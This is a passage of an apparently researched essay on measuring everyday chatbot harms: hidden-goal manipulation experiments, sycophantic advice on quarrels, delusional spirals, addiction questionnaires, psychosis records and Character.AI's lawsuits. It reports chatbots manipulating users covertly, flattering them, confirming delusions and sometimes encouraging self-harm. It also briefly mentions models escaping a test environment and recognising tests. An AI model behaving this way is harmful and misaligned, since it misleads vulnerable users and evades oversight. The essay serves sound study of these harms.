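In those experiments, participants could usually tell that the other side was trying to persuade them. Akbulut and colleagues hid that aim in nine studies, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and involved 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, chose between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two food supplements.

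A third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments. Another third talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, but was told not to deceive anyone. The rest talked to a chatbot that had the same kind of goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. The table shows the share of people who switched, among those who initially preferred the other side.

| Subject | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
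|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investment, the hidden goal made a large difference, but the manipulative tactics added almost nothing. In the policy conversations, the chatbot told to manipulate used at least one such tactic in 30 per cent of its replies and the other chatbot in 9 per cent, yet the two were about equally persuasive. People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to guilt or fear. These appeals may backfire, or the chatbot may have used them with people who were already resisting.

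The tactic counts are uncertain because they were made by another language model, which agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of the difficult cases. The supplement results differ from the rest. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety rules about health made the chatbot dull and repetitive, and that the cards worked unusually well because they looked like customer reviews.

Participants also acted on what the chatbot told them. In the investment task, 62 per cent of those who talked to the chatbot instructed to manipulate them staked some of a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52 per cent of those who read cards. Neither fund was clearly the wrong choice, so the study shows that people followed the chatbot, but does not show that it harmed them.

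A smaller trial included options that were bad for the participant. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about purchases or personal conflicts. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an overpriced product or a habit of blaming oneself. Participants discussed the dilemmas with a neutral assistant, one with a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, or one with both that incentive and a list of psychological tactics.

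In the purchase dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option about 60 per cent of the time with either manipulative assistant. With the neutral assistant, the rate was 36 per cent according to the paper's summary and 28 per cent according to its results. In the personal dilemmas, the rates were about 42 per cent with the manipulative assistants and 13 per cent with the neutral one. Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase dilemmas, 13 per cent of those with the simpler manipulative assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 29 per cent of those whose assistant used psychological tactics.

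No money was at stake, and people may choose more carefully when spending their own. Still, both studies suggest that a chatbot with a hidden goal can mislead people without much psychological skill. Scanning replies for guilt-tripping would therefore miss much of the problem.

### Why the effects may be smaller in ordinary life

AI would probably have less influence outside an experiment. Researchers pay participants to discuss a subject they might otherwise ignore. The effects also fade. In the UK study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. In a real campaign, voters would also hear from the other side, which could use the same technology.

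Persuasive AI can also do good. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). A chatbot that can do this can probably also persuade people of falsehoods, so the net effect depends on who controls it and for what purpose.

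Velez and colleagues ran the most realistic test so far. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

- One group's assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally.
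- Another group had a normal assistant.
- The last group also had a normal assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single conversation with open persuasion moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

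The main obstacle was getting the subject into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to every group's app, and the share rose to 60 per cent. Brief remarks were also much weaker than a proper argument. Even if the whole effect came from the people who had seen such a remark, it would average 0.057 standard deviations each, less than a sixth of the effect of an open conversation.

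A company that pushed users harder would risk discovery. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers.

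Their own data suggest an exception, because hidden persuasion worked moderately well when the user was already discussing the subject. Before the main test, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions to be either positive or balanced about it. People with the positive version ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later.

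The field test also covered only one fairly obscure policy, and the researchers paid people to use the assistant. A shift of 1 percentage point could decide a close election, but the uncertainty ranges from 1.6 points opposite to the intended direction to 3.7 points in that direction. The test is good evidence against the idea that AI can covertly change many people's political views, but much weaker evidence about decisions people regularly ask for advice on.

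### Flattering advice about a quarrel

After an argument, people may well ask a chatbot who was right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

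The forum can be wrong, since it hears only one side, but the chatbots also hear only that side. A chatbot would have reassured half of these writers when other people thought they should apologise.

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of such reassurance in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot for eight rounds of messages. Those who used the flattering chatbot felt about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about half a point, or 10 per cent, lower. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, with willingness to make amends 21 to 28 per cent lower.

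The tone of the reply made no clear difference, and neither did telling people it came from an AI or another person. A label warning users that they are talking to a machine therefore probably wouldn't help. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in an earlier preprint with the same title. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider how that person saw it. Participants still rated its replies about 9 per cent better and were more willing to use it again.

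These experiments measured people's intentions just after the conversation, and someone who is angry and says he won't apologise may do so a few days later. The experiments also had no group that received no advice, so part of the gap may have come from the non-flattering chatbot making people more willing to apologise. That would still be a reason to prefer that chatbot, but it would mean flattery itself does less damage than the comparison suggests.

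### Distorted judgement in real conversations

To study how often chatbots affect people's judgement in real life, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The study looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

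A language model rated each risk as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Of the three risks, the risk of false beliefs was most often rated severe, in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

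In the conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk of false beliefs, Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed more often than it invented facts, which was rare. When someone described being stalked by a network of conspirators, for example, Claude wrote "CONFIRMED". In many other conversations, users asked Claude to judge whether a partner was "toxic" or to give them the exact words of a message to send.

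The rating shows only that a conversation could distort someone's judgement. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and regretted it at once. One summary of these cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, because few people return to a chatbot to describe how its advice turned out.

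The true rates could also be lower. The language model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart, so a moderate case rated severe would count as agreement. Severe cases are so rare that wrongly flagging one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would account for most of them. The study also didn't compare AI advice with human advice, and friends sometimes tell people that their ex-partners are toxic too.

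Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over that period, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed too. Users gave conversations with such a risk a thumbs-up more often than average, except when there were signs they had acted against their own values. As in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people liked replies that could mislead them, which is a problem for any company that trains its models on users' approval.

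### What a field test of advice would need to show

Velez and colleagues tested political influence, but nobody has yet run a similar test for personal advice. Such a test would give regular users either a normal assistant or one with a hidden slant, perhaps towards a brand or towards taking the user's side in a dispute. It would record how often they asked for relevant advice, what they bought or whether they apologised, and whether any difference between the groups lasted for months.

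The study would also have to separate manipulation from persuasion. One way would be to tell people at the end that the assistant was slanted and ask whether they stood by their decisions. Those who had heard good reasons should mostly stand by them. Some people would change their minds only because they were annoyed at being deceived, so the researchers would also need a comparison group that used an assistant with no slant but was told it had one.

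Such a test would need many people. Suppose one user in ten asks for advice about a purchase, and the slanted assistant sways a fifth of them. The share of all users who buy the product would then rise by 2 percentage points, say from 20 to 22 per cent. To detect that reliably, the test would need about 6,500 people in each group, about six times as many as Velez and colleagues had on average. Researchers could also test only small purchases and minor quarrels, because risking someone's savings or marriage for an experiment would be wrong. AI companies have enough users to run the test, but a company might not want to publish a finding that its assistant misleads people.

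## Can the harms be counted?

A funder comparing everyday harms with catastrophes needs to know how many people chatbots have hurt, and evidence that a chatbot can sway people's decisions doesn't provide that number. Everyday harms ought to be easier to measure because they have already happened. Researchers look for them in questionnaires, companies' data on their own users, incident databases, and the files and chat logs of individual cases. These sources show that severe cases exist and that many users show warning signs, but not yet how many people are worse off because of a chatbot.

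### Questionnaires

Most surveys of problematic use ask people how much they agree with a list of statements, then add up the answers. Dagnino and colleagues describe one that includes "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", which is close to the loss of control in Goodman's definition of addiction. The same survey includes "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". Someone could agree with the last statement without having a problem. Researchers have adapted many such scales from ones for smartphones, computers and social media, and one study took seven items from a scale for fast food addiction. Researchers who borrow items assume that heavy AI use works like other addictions, which the surveys are supposed to test.

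A satirical experiment shows that questionnaires can classify ordinary behaviour as addiction. *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)* (Satchell, Fido and colleagues, 2020) adapted popular scales for social media addiction by replacing "Facebook" with "spending time with friends". The new scale passed the usual checks, since people's scores were fairly stable over four weeks and matched their personalities in plausible ways. The team then applied a common scoring rule that classifies people as addicted if they answer "neither agree nor disagree" or higher on more than half of the items. By that rule, 69 per cent of the 807 participants were addicted to spending time with friends.

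Published rates of problematic chatbot use deserve similar suspicion. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) reports that 17 per cent of Chinese adolescents in one survey were dependent on AI, rising to 24 per cent a semester later, and that 33 per cent of 248 Zimbabwean students showed addictive patterns. The Chinese survey shrank from 5,057 people to 3,843 between the two rounds, so part of the rise may reflect who stayed in it. Rates also depend on the cut-off. In *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers*, the "high" band starts at the 75th percentile, so about a quarter of the original sample had to fall into it, however little they used AI. The scale's developers say it is a screening tool and can't diagnose anyone.

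In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) object that studies of chatbot addiction lack convincing evidence of impaired control or damage to people's lives. Impram and colleagues raise a similar objection. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, adapted its scale from one about human relationships and did not measure whether AI use interfered with participants' lives.

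Questionnaires can also miss people who think they have a problem. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 said they felt dependent on chatbots. On average, even these 74 disagreed with the statements in existing dependence scales. They described turning to a chatbot before anything else, and feeling their skills fade as they handed over schoolwork and decisions. One felt a need to consult a chatbot before making a decision. The 74 used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but session length did not clearly differ.

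Some of the 74 may have meant only that they use chatbots a lot, since they were also more enthusiastic about AI than the rest. But a scale built around craving and emotional attachment will overlook someone who feels neither but can no longer plan a week without AI. It would be better to ask directly about failure and damage. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* includes one such item, "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success" (GAI is generative AI). Researchers would still have to compare the scores with clinicians' interviews to find out how many high scorers are unwell.

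### What a company can see

A chatbot's maker has its users' conversations, so it doesn't have to rely on what users say about themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of users show signs of trouble in a given week. The last column of the table applies those shares to the 1.2 billion weekly users the company reported in September 2026, which assumes the shares have not changed.

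| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. OpenAI also warns that its detection system wrongly flags some conversations, and that small differences in method can change the results greatly. Suppose, for example, that 500 people in every million are in trouble, and the system detects 90 per cent of them but also flags one in every thousand other people. It would flag 450 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the company would report a rate of 0.145 per cent when the true rate was 0.05 per cent. A system that missed most cases and rarely raised a false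 alarm would instead report too low a rate.

A weekly share is also hard to turn into a yearly one. The yearly share is still 0.15 per cent if the same people show heightened attachment all year, but nearly 8 per cent if every case lasts a week and affects someone new. OpenAI could calculate the yearly share from its own records, but the announcement doesn't include it or the detection system's error rates.

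None of these figures measures harm done by ChatGPT. Someone who plans suicide and mentions it to ChatGPT appears in the table whether it made things worse, helped or had no effect.

### Incidents in the news

Two databases try to record AI harms. According to Rowe and colleagues, a monitor at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to find incidents in international news and has catalogued over 17,000. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public, has over 1,600. The two count roughly the same thing, so the tenfold difference suggests that the totals depend heavily on how each database collects its entries.

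What counts as one entry also varies. OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis and Mental Health Crisis* (2026) covers several users' delusions, hospital stays and family breakdowns in a single entry. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is about a Danish study of patients' records. The entry's AI-generated text includes the claim that chatbots "directly led to" worse mental health, but the researchers emphasise that they did not establish a direct causal link.

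Journalists report deaths and lawsuits, but rarely a student who fails a degree after months of talking to an AI companion late into the night. A rise in the number of entries could therefore reflect more harm, more users or more news coverage.

Reddit posts capture some of what newspapers leave out, and Rowe and colleagues estimate that their filter found 97 per cent of the relevant ones. That figure comes from a test on 100 posts, half of which the filter had flagged, whereas it flagged only a tenth of the full collection. The test results imply that about one in 50 of the posts it rejected was relevant. If that rate held across all 5.1 million rejected posts, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found closer to 80 per cent of the total. This estimate depends on a single post in the test, so the true figure could easily be higher or lower.

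### Patients, plaintiffs and chat logs

Hospital records come closer to measuring serious harm. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for words such as "chatbot". They found 38 patients, or 0.07 per cent, whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. They also found patients who used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for instance to understand their symptoms.

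*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search at an American medical centre. Among 215,712 people who had received mental health care, the search found 28 (0.013 per cent) whose psychosis a chatbot appeared to have worsened. The Danish rate looks five times higher, but it includes suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. According to *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026), 11 of the 38 Danish patients had worse delusions. That puts the Danish rate for delusions at 0.02 per cent, much closer to the American figure.

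Both studies could find only cases in which staff had asked about chatbots, or heard about them from the patient, and written it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, thinks these cases are "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks greater awareness among staff explains part of the rise in such notes.

Bergson and colleagues' claim that the figure from their hospital study converges with OpenAI's is misleading. OpenAI counted messages and weekly users, while the hospital study counted patients over more than three years. Unlike OpenAI's estimate, the hospital study also required evidence that a chatbot had made the illness worse.

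Lawsuits can reveal company documents that researchers would never otherwise see, but a family can sue only if it knows about the conversations.

Donated chat logs give the most detail. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who had reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as they otherwise did.

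When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested help in 56 per cent of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 per cent. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases according to the paper's introduction, but in 17 per cent according to a later passage.

These percentages describe 19 people and can't be applied to ordinary users. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion, and they had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, whom chatbots may flatter just as much. But the study does provide a useful check on automated counting. A language model labelled the messages, and two researchers read every one it marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 marked as violent.

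Researchers can also turn logs into tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) takes 677 stretches of conversation from 18 users who reported delusional spirals and checks how other models would have replied. Current chatbots still showed the behaviour associated with these spirals. Researchers can repeat a test like this on each new model. It measures how often a chatbot responds badly in a dangerous conversation, even if they don't know how many such conversations take place.

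### One user in a thousand

A harm can be too rare for a trial to detect and still affect many people. If a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users seriously harms 0.1 per cent of them, it harms 1.2 million people. A trial that gave the chatbot to 1,000 typical users would include one such person on average, and more than a third of such trials would include none.

If a trial of 1,000 people finds no serious harm, a standard statistical rule implies that the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 3.6 million people out of 1.2 billion. If 0.1 per cent of people would have a crisis anyway and the chatbot doubles that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. The largest of the month-long trials of chatbot use had about 2,000 participants in total.

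The small average effects in those trials could also conceal benefits. The table shows invented results for 1,000 users, with wellbeing measured in points.

| Effect of the chatbot | Users | Change for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 30 | −20 | −600 |
| Benefit | 60 | +10 | +600 |
| None | 910 | 0 | 0 |

Thirty people are much worse off, but the average change is zero, so a headline might wrongly report that chatbots make no difference. A ban would protect those 30 people but deprive 60 others of a benefit. Because the chatbot raises some users' wellbeing and lowers that of others, researchers could check whether wellbeing varies more among users than among other people. But if wellbeing normally has a standard deviation of 20 points, these effects would typically increase it by only about 2 per cent, which a trial of this size couldn't distinguish from chance. It would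 help more to identify in advance who is likely to be vulnerable, such as people with a history of psychosis, and study them separately with proper safeguards.

### Who would have been ill anyway

Even a perfect count of users in crisis would include people whom chatbots had not harmed. Suppose 30 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness each year, which is close to published estimates. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 360,000 people a year even if AI contributed nothing, and some of them would discuss their delusions with a chatbot. If chatbots raised the risk by 10%, they would cause another 36,000 cases, but a doctor could not tell whether any given patient was one of them.

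Individual cases show how hard it is to count the harms chatbots cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking drugs. A chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. It probably made his condition worse, but the drugs alone might have put him in hospital. Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 patients and had set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy.

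Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than among patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. Chatbots may be especially dangerous at that stage. Or people whose ideas are just becoming strange may be more likely to explore them with a chatbot, because they have no diagnosis and nobody has warned them against it.

Better health records could narrow this down. If doctors routinely asked new patients about their use of AI, as Bergson and colleagues recommend, researchers could compare those who became ill with similar people who did not. They would need information from before the illness began, since psychosis can lead someone to spend all night talking to a chatbot. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history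 and treatment records. That should help to establish whether the illness or the heavy chatbot use came first.

Staggered releases would be another source of evidence. Suppose a company adds long-term memory to its chatbot in one country in March and in a similar country in September. In the months between, weekly admissions for psychosis rise from 100 to 104 in the first country and from 100 to 101 in the second. The difference of three admissions a week is an estimate of the feature's effect, if nothing else changed in only one of the countries. Weekly counts of about 100 often vary by 10 by chance, so researchers would need many weeks of data, preferably from several countries.

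Counting cases before and after GPT-4o's release in May 2024 is a poor substitute for such a comparison. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of their 28 cases came after the release, but chatbot use was also growing and doctors were hearing more about the problem. A company could get clearer evidence by giving a new feature to randomly chosen accounts first. To learn whether the feature affected hospital admissions, it would have to link those accounts to medical records, which would require users' consent and strong privacy protection.

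### Measuring something that has not happened

The absence of any AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 50 per cent a year, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's release.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe therefore depend on forecasts, including surveys in which experts rate different risks. Researchers can check how well a forecaster predicts next year's events, but that skill may not extend to an unprecedented event. If someone puts the risk at 1 per cent and nothing happens, the forecast could have been right, ten times too high or ten times too low.

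Capability tests are much more exact, but they cover only part of what would have to go wrong. Suppose a test shows that a model can help with a biological attack. The yearly risk also depends on the chances that somebody tries, that the safeguards fail and that the attack succeeds. If the estimates are 10, 10 and 1 per cent, the result is 0.01 per cent a year. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the result could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, however precise the test was.

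People can count near misses, such as the escape of OpenAI's models from a restricted environment during a test. But outsiders learn only about those that a company notices and discloses, so the count has the same weakness as a database built from news reports. Aviation regulators can also compare near misses with actual crashes to judge how dangerous each kind of near miss is, but nobody can make that comparison for AI catastrophes.

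| Quantity | Everyday harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| How often a model behaves badly in a test | Known for the situations tested | Known for the situations tested, unless the model recognises the test |
| How often warning signs appear in real use | Companies can estimate it roughly | Known only for disclosed near misses |
| How much harm AI causes | Unknown, but better data could narrow it | No past cases from which to estimate it |
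| How much a safeguard reduces the harm | Large trials could measure it | Tests can measure its effect on single steps |

Everyday harms are easier to measure, then, but mostly because companies already hold much of the missing data and hospitals could collect more. Poor counts also make remedies harder to judge. With the hypothetical detection system that flagged 1,450 people in every million, a remedy that halved the number truly in trouble would lower the flagged total only to about 1,225, a fall of 16 per cent. The company could correct for this by asking clinicians to review a random sample of the flagged conversations, but a forecaster who says that a safeguard has halved the risk of catastrophe has no such sample to review.

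## How fast the harms arrive

Researchers need months or years to follow users and review their conversations, and meanwhile people go on using the chatbot. The wait between a product's release and a remedy for its harms has four parts:

1. from release to wide use
2. from wide use to harm
3. from harm to evidence that the product caused it
4. from evidence to a response by a company or a government

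If transformative AI arrives soon, there may not be time for all four.

### From release to a hundred million users

Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, from February 2004 to August 2008. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had about 100 million monthly users within two months. By OpenAI's stricter weekly count, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Facebook took more than eight years to reach a billion monthly users.

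Personal agents, which carry out tasks for people as well as answering questions, could spread even faster. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, for customers on its more expensive plans in September 2026 and opened them to people paying $20 a month on 2 December. They can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with a rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half. Some of them may never use it again, but companies like these can offer an agent to people who already use their other products instead of having to find new customers.

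When a product gains users quickly, each later delay in fixing it harms more people. If it harms the same share of its users every year, a year's delay harms twelve times as many people at 1.2 billion users as at 100 million.

### From wide use to a response

Some of social media's harm seems to have come before wide use. Facebook reached American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, and in a 2022 paper the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. A Danish experiment published in 2016 had already found that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt more satisfied with their lives. Good evidence of harm took between 12 and 18 years to appear, depending on which study one accepts. Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect in December 2025.

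The first widely reported death linked to a chatbot came almost at once. In March 2023, a Belgian man's widow said that he had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. The trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab appeared two years later, in March 2025. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

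| Interval | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Release to 100 million users | 4½ years (Facebook) | 2 months (ChatGPT) |
| Wide use to harm | None, since early users were affected | About 2 months, to the first widely reported death |
| Harm to evidence | 12 to 18 years | 2 years for attachment, unfinished for severe harm |
| Evidence to response | 3 to 9 years | 8 months |
| Release to response | Nearly 22 years | About 3 years |

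Choosing other dates would change these figures, though probably not which column is longer. Meta restricted teenagers' Instagram accounts in September 2024, and counting that as the response would shorten the social media total by about a year. Replika was available from 2017, and counting from then would lengthen the chatbot total to eight years.

However, the eight months between the MIT trial and Character.AI's restrictions on teenagers are a poor measure of how quickly companies respond to research. The trial found small effects in adults, and the company was reacting to lawsuits and regulators. It acted before anyone had shown how often chatbots cause serious harm.

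A bigger problem is that ChatGPT is only four years old, so nobody could have seen it cause a harm that takes ten years to develop. If half the people a product harms show it after one year and the other half after ten, an observer in the fourth year would see only the early cases and conclude that the harm takes a year to appear. Slow harms, which might include a gradual loss of friends or professional skills, are missing from the chatbot column.

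### Character.AI from launch to auction

Character.AI went through all of this quickly. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded it in 2021 and opened a test version to the public in September 2022. Within months, investors valued the company at $1 billion.

Sewell Setzer, the Florida boy whose companion asked him to come home, started using the app in April 2023 (Rissman 2024, *Teenager took his own life after falling in love with AI chatbot*). The Belgian widow had told her story a month earlier. Setzer then quit the basketball team, fell behind at school and shut himself in his room, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. His family found him a tutor and a therapist. His mother, Megan Garcia, says she discovered his relationship with the chatbot only after he died in February 2024.

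His family could see the harm within months, but not its possible cause. A therapist who had asked about chatbots might have found that possible cause in a single appointment, which is another reason for clinicians to ask.

Garcia sued in October 2024, eight months after her son's death. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* describes this as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. The project brought the case with the Social Media Victims Law Center (Tech Policy Press, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*). By May 2025, the judge had refused to dismiss it. Chatbots may have reached court so soon partly because the case involved lawyers who already knew how to sue social media companies.

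Other families also sued. Nolan (2025) reported on 29 October 2025 that Character.AI would end open-ended chats for under-18s and introduce age checks. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, confirms that the change took effect on 25 November. That was 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his family sued, but only 27 days after the announcement. Most of the delay therefore came before the company decided to act, so a technical fix wouldn't have shortened it much.

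According to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), Character.ai agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. Settlements can pay families sooner than a trial would, but no court will decide whether the chatbot caused the deaths, so other families and researchers learn less from the cases.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company's filings describe the business as unsustainable even without its legal costs. The bankruptcy is therefore not clear evidence that the market punished a harmful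 product, since the company could have failed however well it treated its users.

Character.ai's bankruptcy may change little for adult users except who owns the app. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A court still has to approve both deals, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Adults will keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts of under-18s will not pass to the buyer.

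It could matter more to people whose injuries appear later. Buyers in such sales usually take over a company's assets free of most old claims. Someone who realises in 2032 that they lost their twenties to an AI companion may find that the company responsible has no money left. The threat of a lawsuit therefore works best against harms that appear while the company can still pay, which is another reason to expect courts to deal better with sudden harms than with gradual ones.

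### Easy to change or easy to understand

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so many people rely on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Chatbots fit the dilemma imperfectly, because their makers had some warning. DeepMind's 2021 catalogue listed overreliance and manipulation as harms to expect, a year before Character.AI opened to the public. But the catalogue didn't estimate how many people would be affected or how badly, and there were no victims to cite, so a start-up had little reason to give up its teenage users.

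Chatbots are also easier than most technologies to change once they are in wide use. A carmaker has to recall its cars one by one, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Companion chatbots are harder to change because users become attached to them. Unlike most harms, this dependence makes its own remedy more painful. People grieve when a company alters their companion, and they complain or leave, so the longer the company waits to make a safety change, the more it has to lose.

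One way out of the dilemma is to work on harms before they happen. The philosopher Seth Lazar defended this approach in 2025 against critics who think it feeds hype, distracts from present problems and rests on bad predictions. He accepts that nobody can predict a technology's overall effect on society. He proposes the narrower question of what dangers and opportunities would arise, given today's institutions, if AI systems gained abilities that plausibly extend those they have now. He calls the limit of such reasoning the technological horizon. Past it, AI systems or societies would be so different from today's that people would only be guessing.

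Lazar thinks this work is most useful when four conditions hold:

- the technology is improving quickly
- discoveries reach the public soon after researchers make them
- the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad
- somebody can still influence which of them happens

His example of success is the response to discrimination by machine-learning systems that help make decisions about people. He thinks these systems have done less damage than the early research suggested they might, because researchers exposed the problem early, proposed fixes and campaigned against the worst uses. This is plausible but hard to check, because the damage would also have been less than expected if the early research had overestimated the risk.

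Early warnings about dependence achieved little, perhaps partly because testing for it takes real users and several weeks. By contrast, a researcher can test a decision system for bias on existing records before anyone uses it, and show the developer the result. Anticipating a harm probably helps most when there is a quick test for it.

Testers could look for some harms from personal agents before those harms reach users. In the experiments on manipulation, a chatbot with a hidden goal still had to persuade people to choose a particular product. An agent with the same goal could buy the product itself, and a busy user might never compare prices. A tester could give an agent the same shopping list with and without a commercial incentive and compare what it buys. This would take days, harm nobody, and not require predicting whether a company will build such an agent.

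Lazar suspects even transformative AI falls within the horizon, though he admits this is debatable. He expects it to resemble current systems, come from the same companies and arrive in a world much like the present one. These assumptions are more plausible if it arrives in the next few years than if it takes until mid-century.

### When transformative AI might arrive

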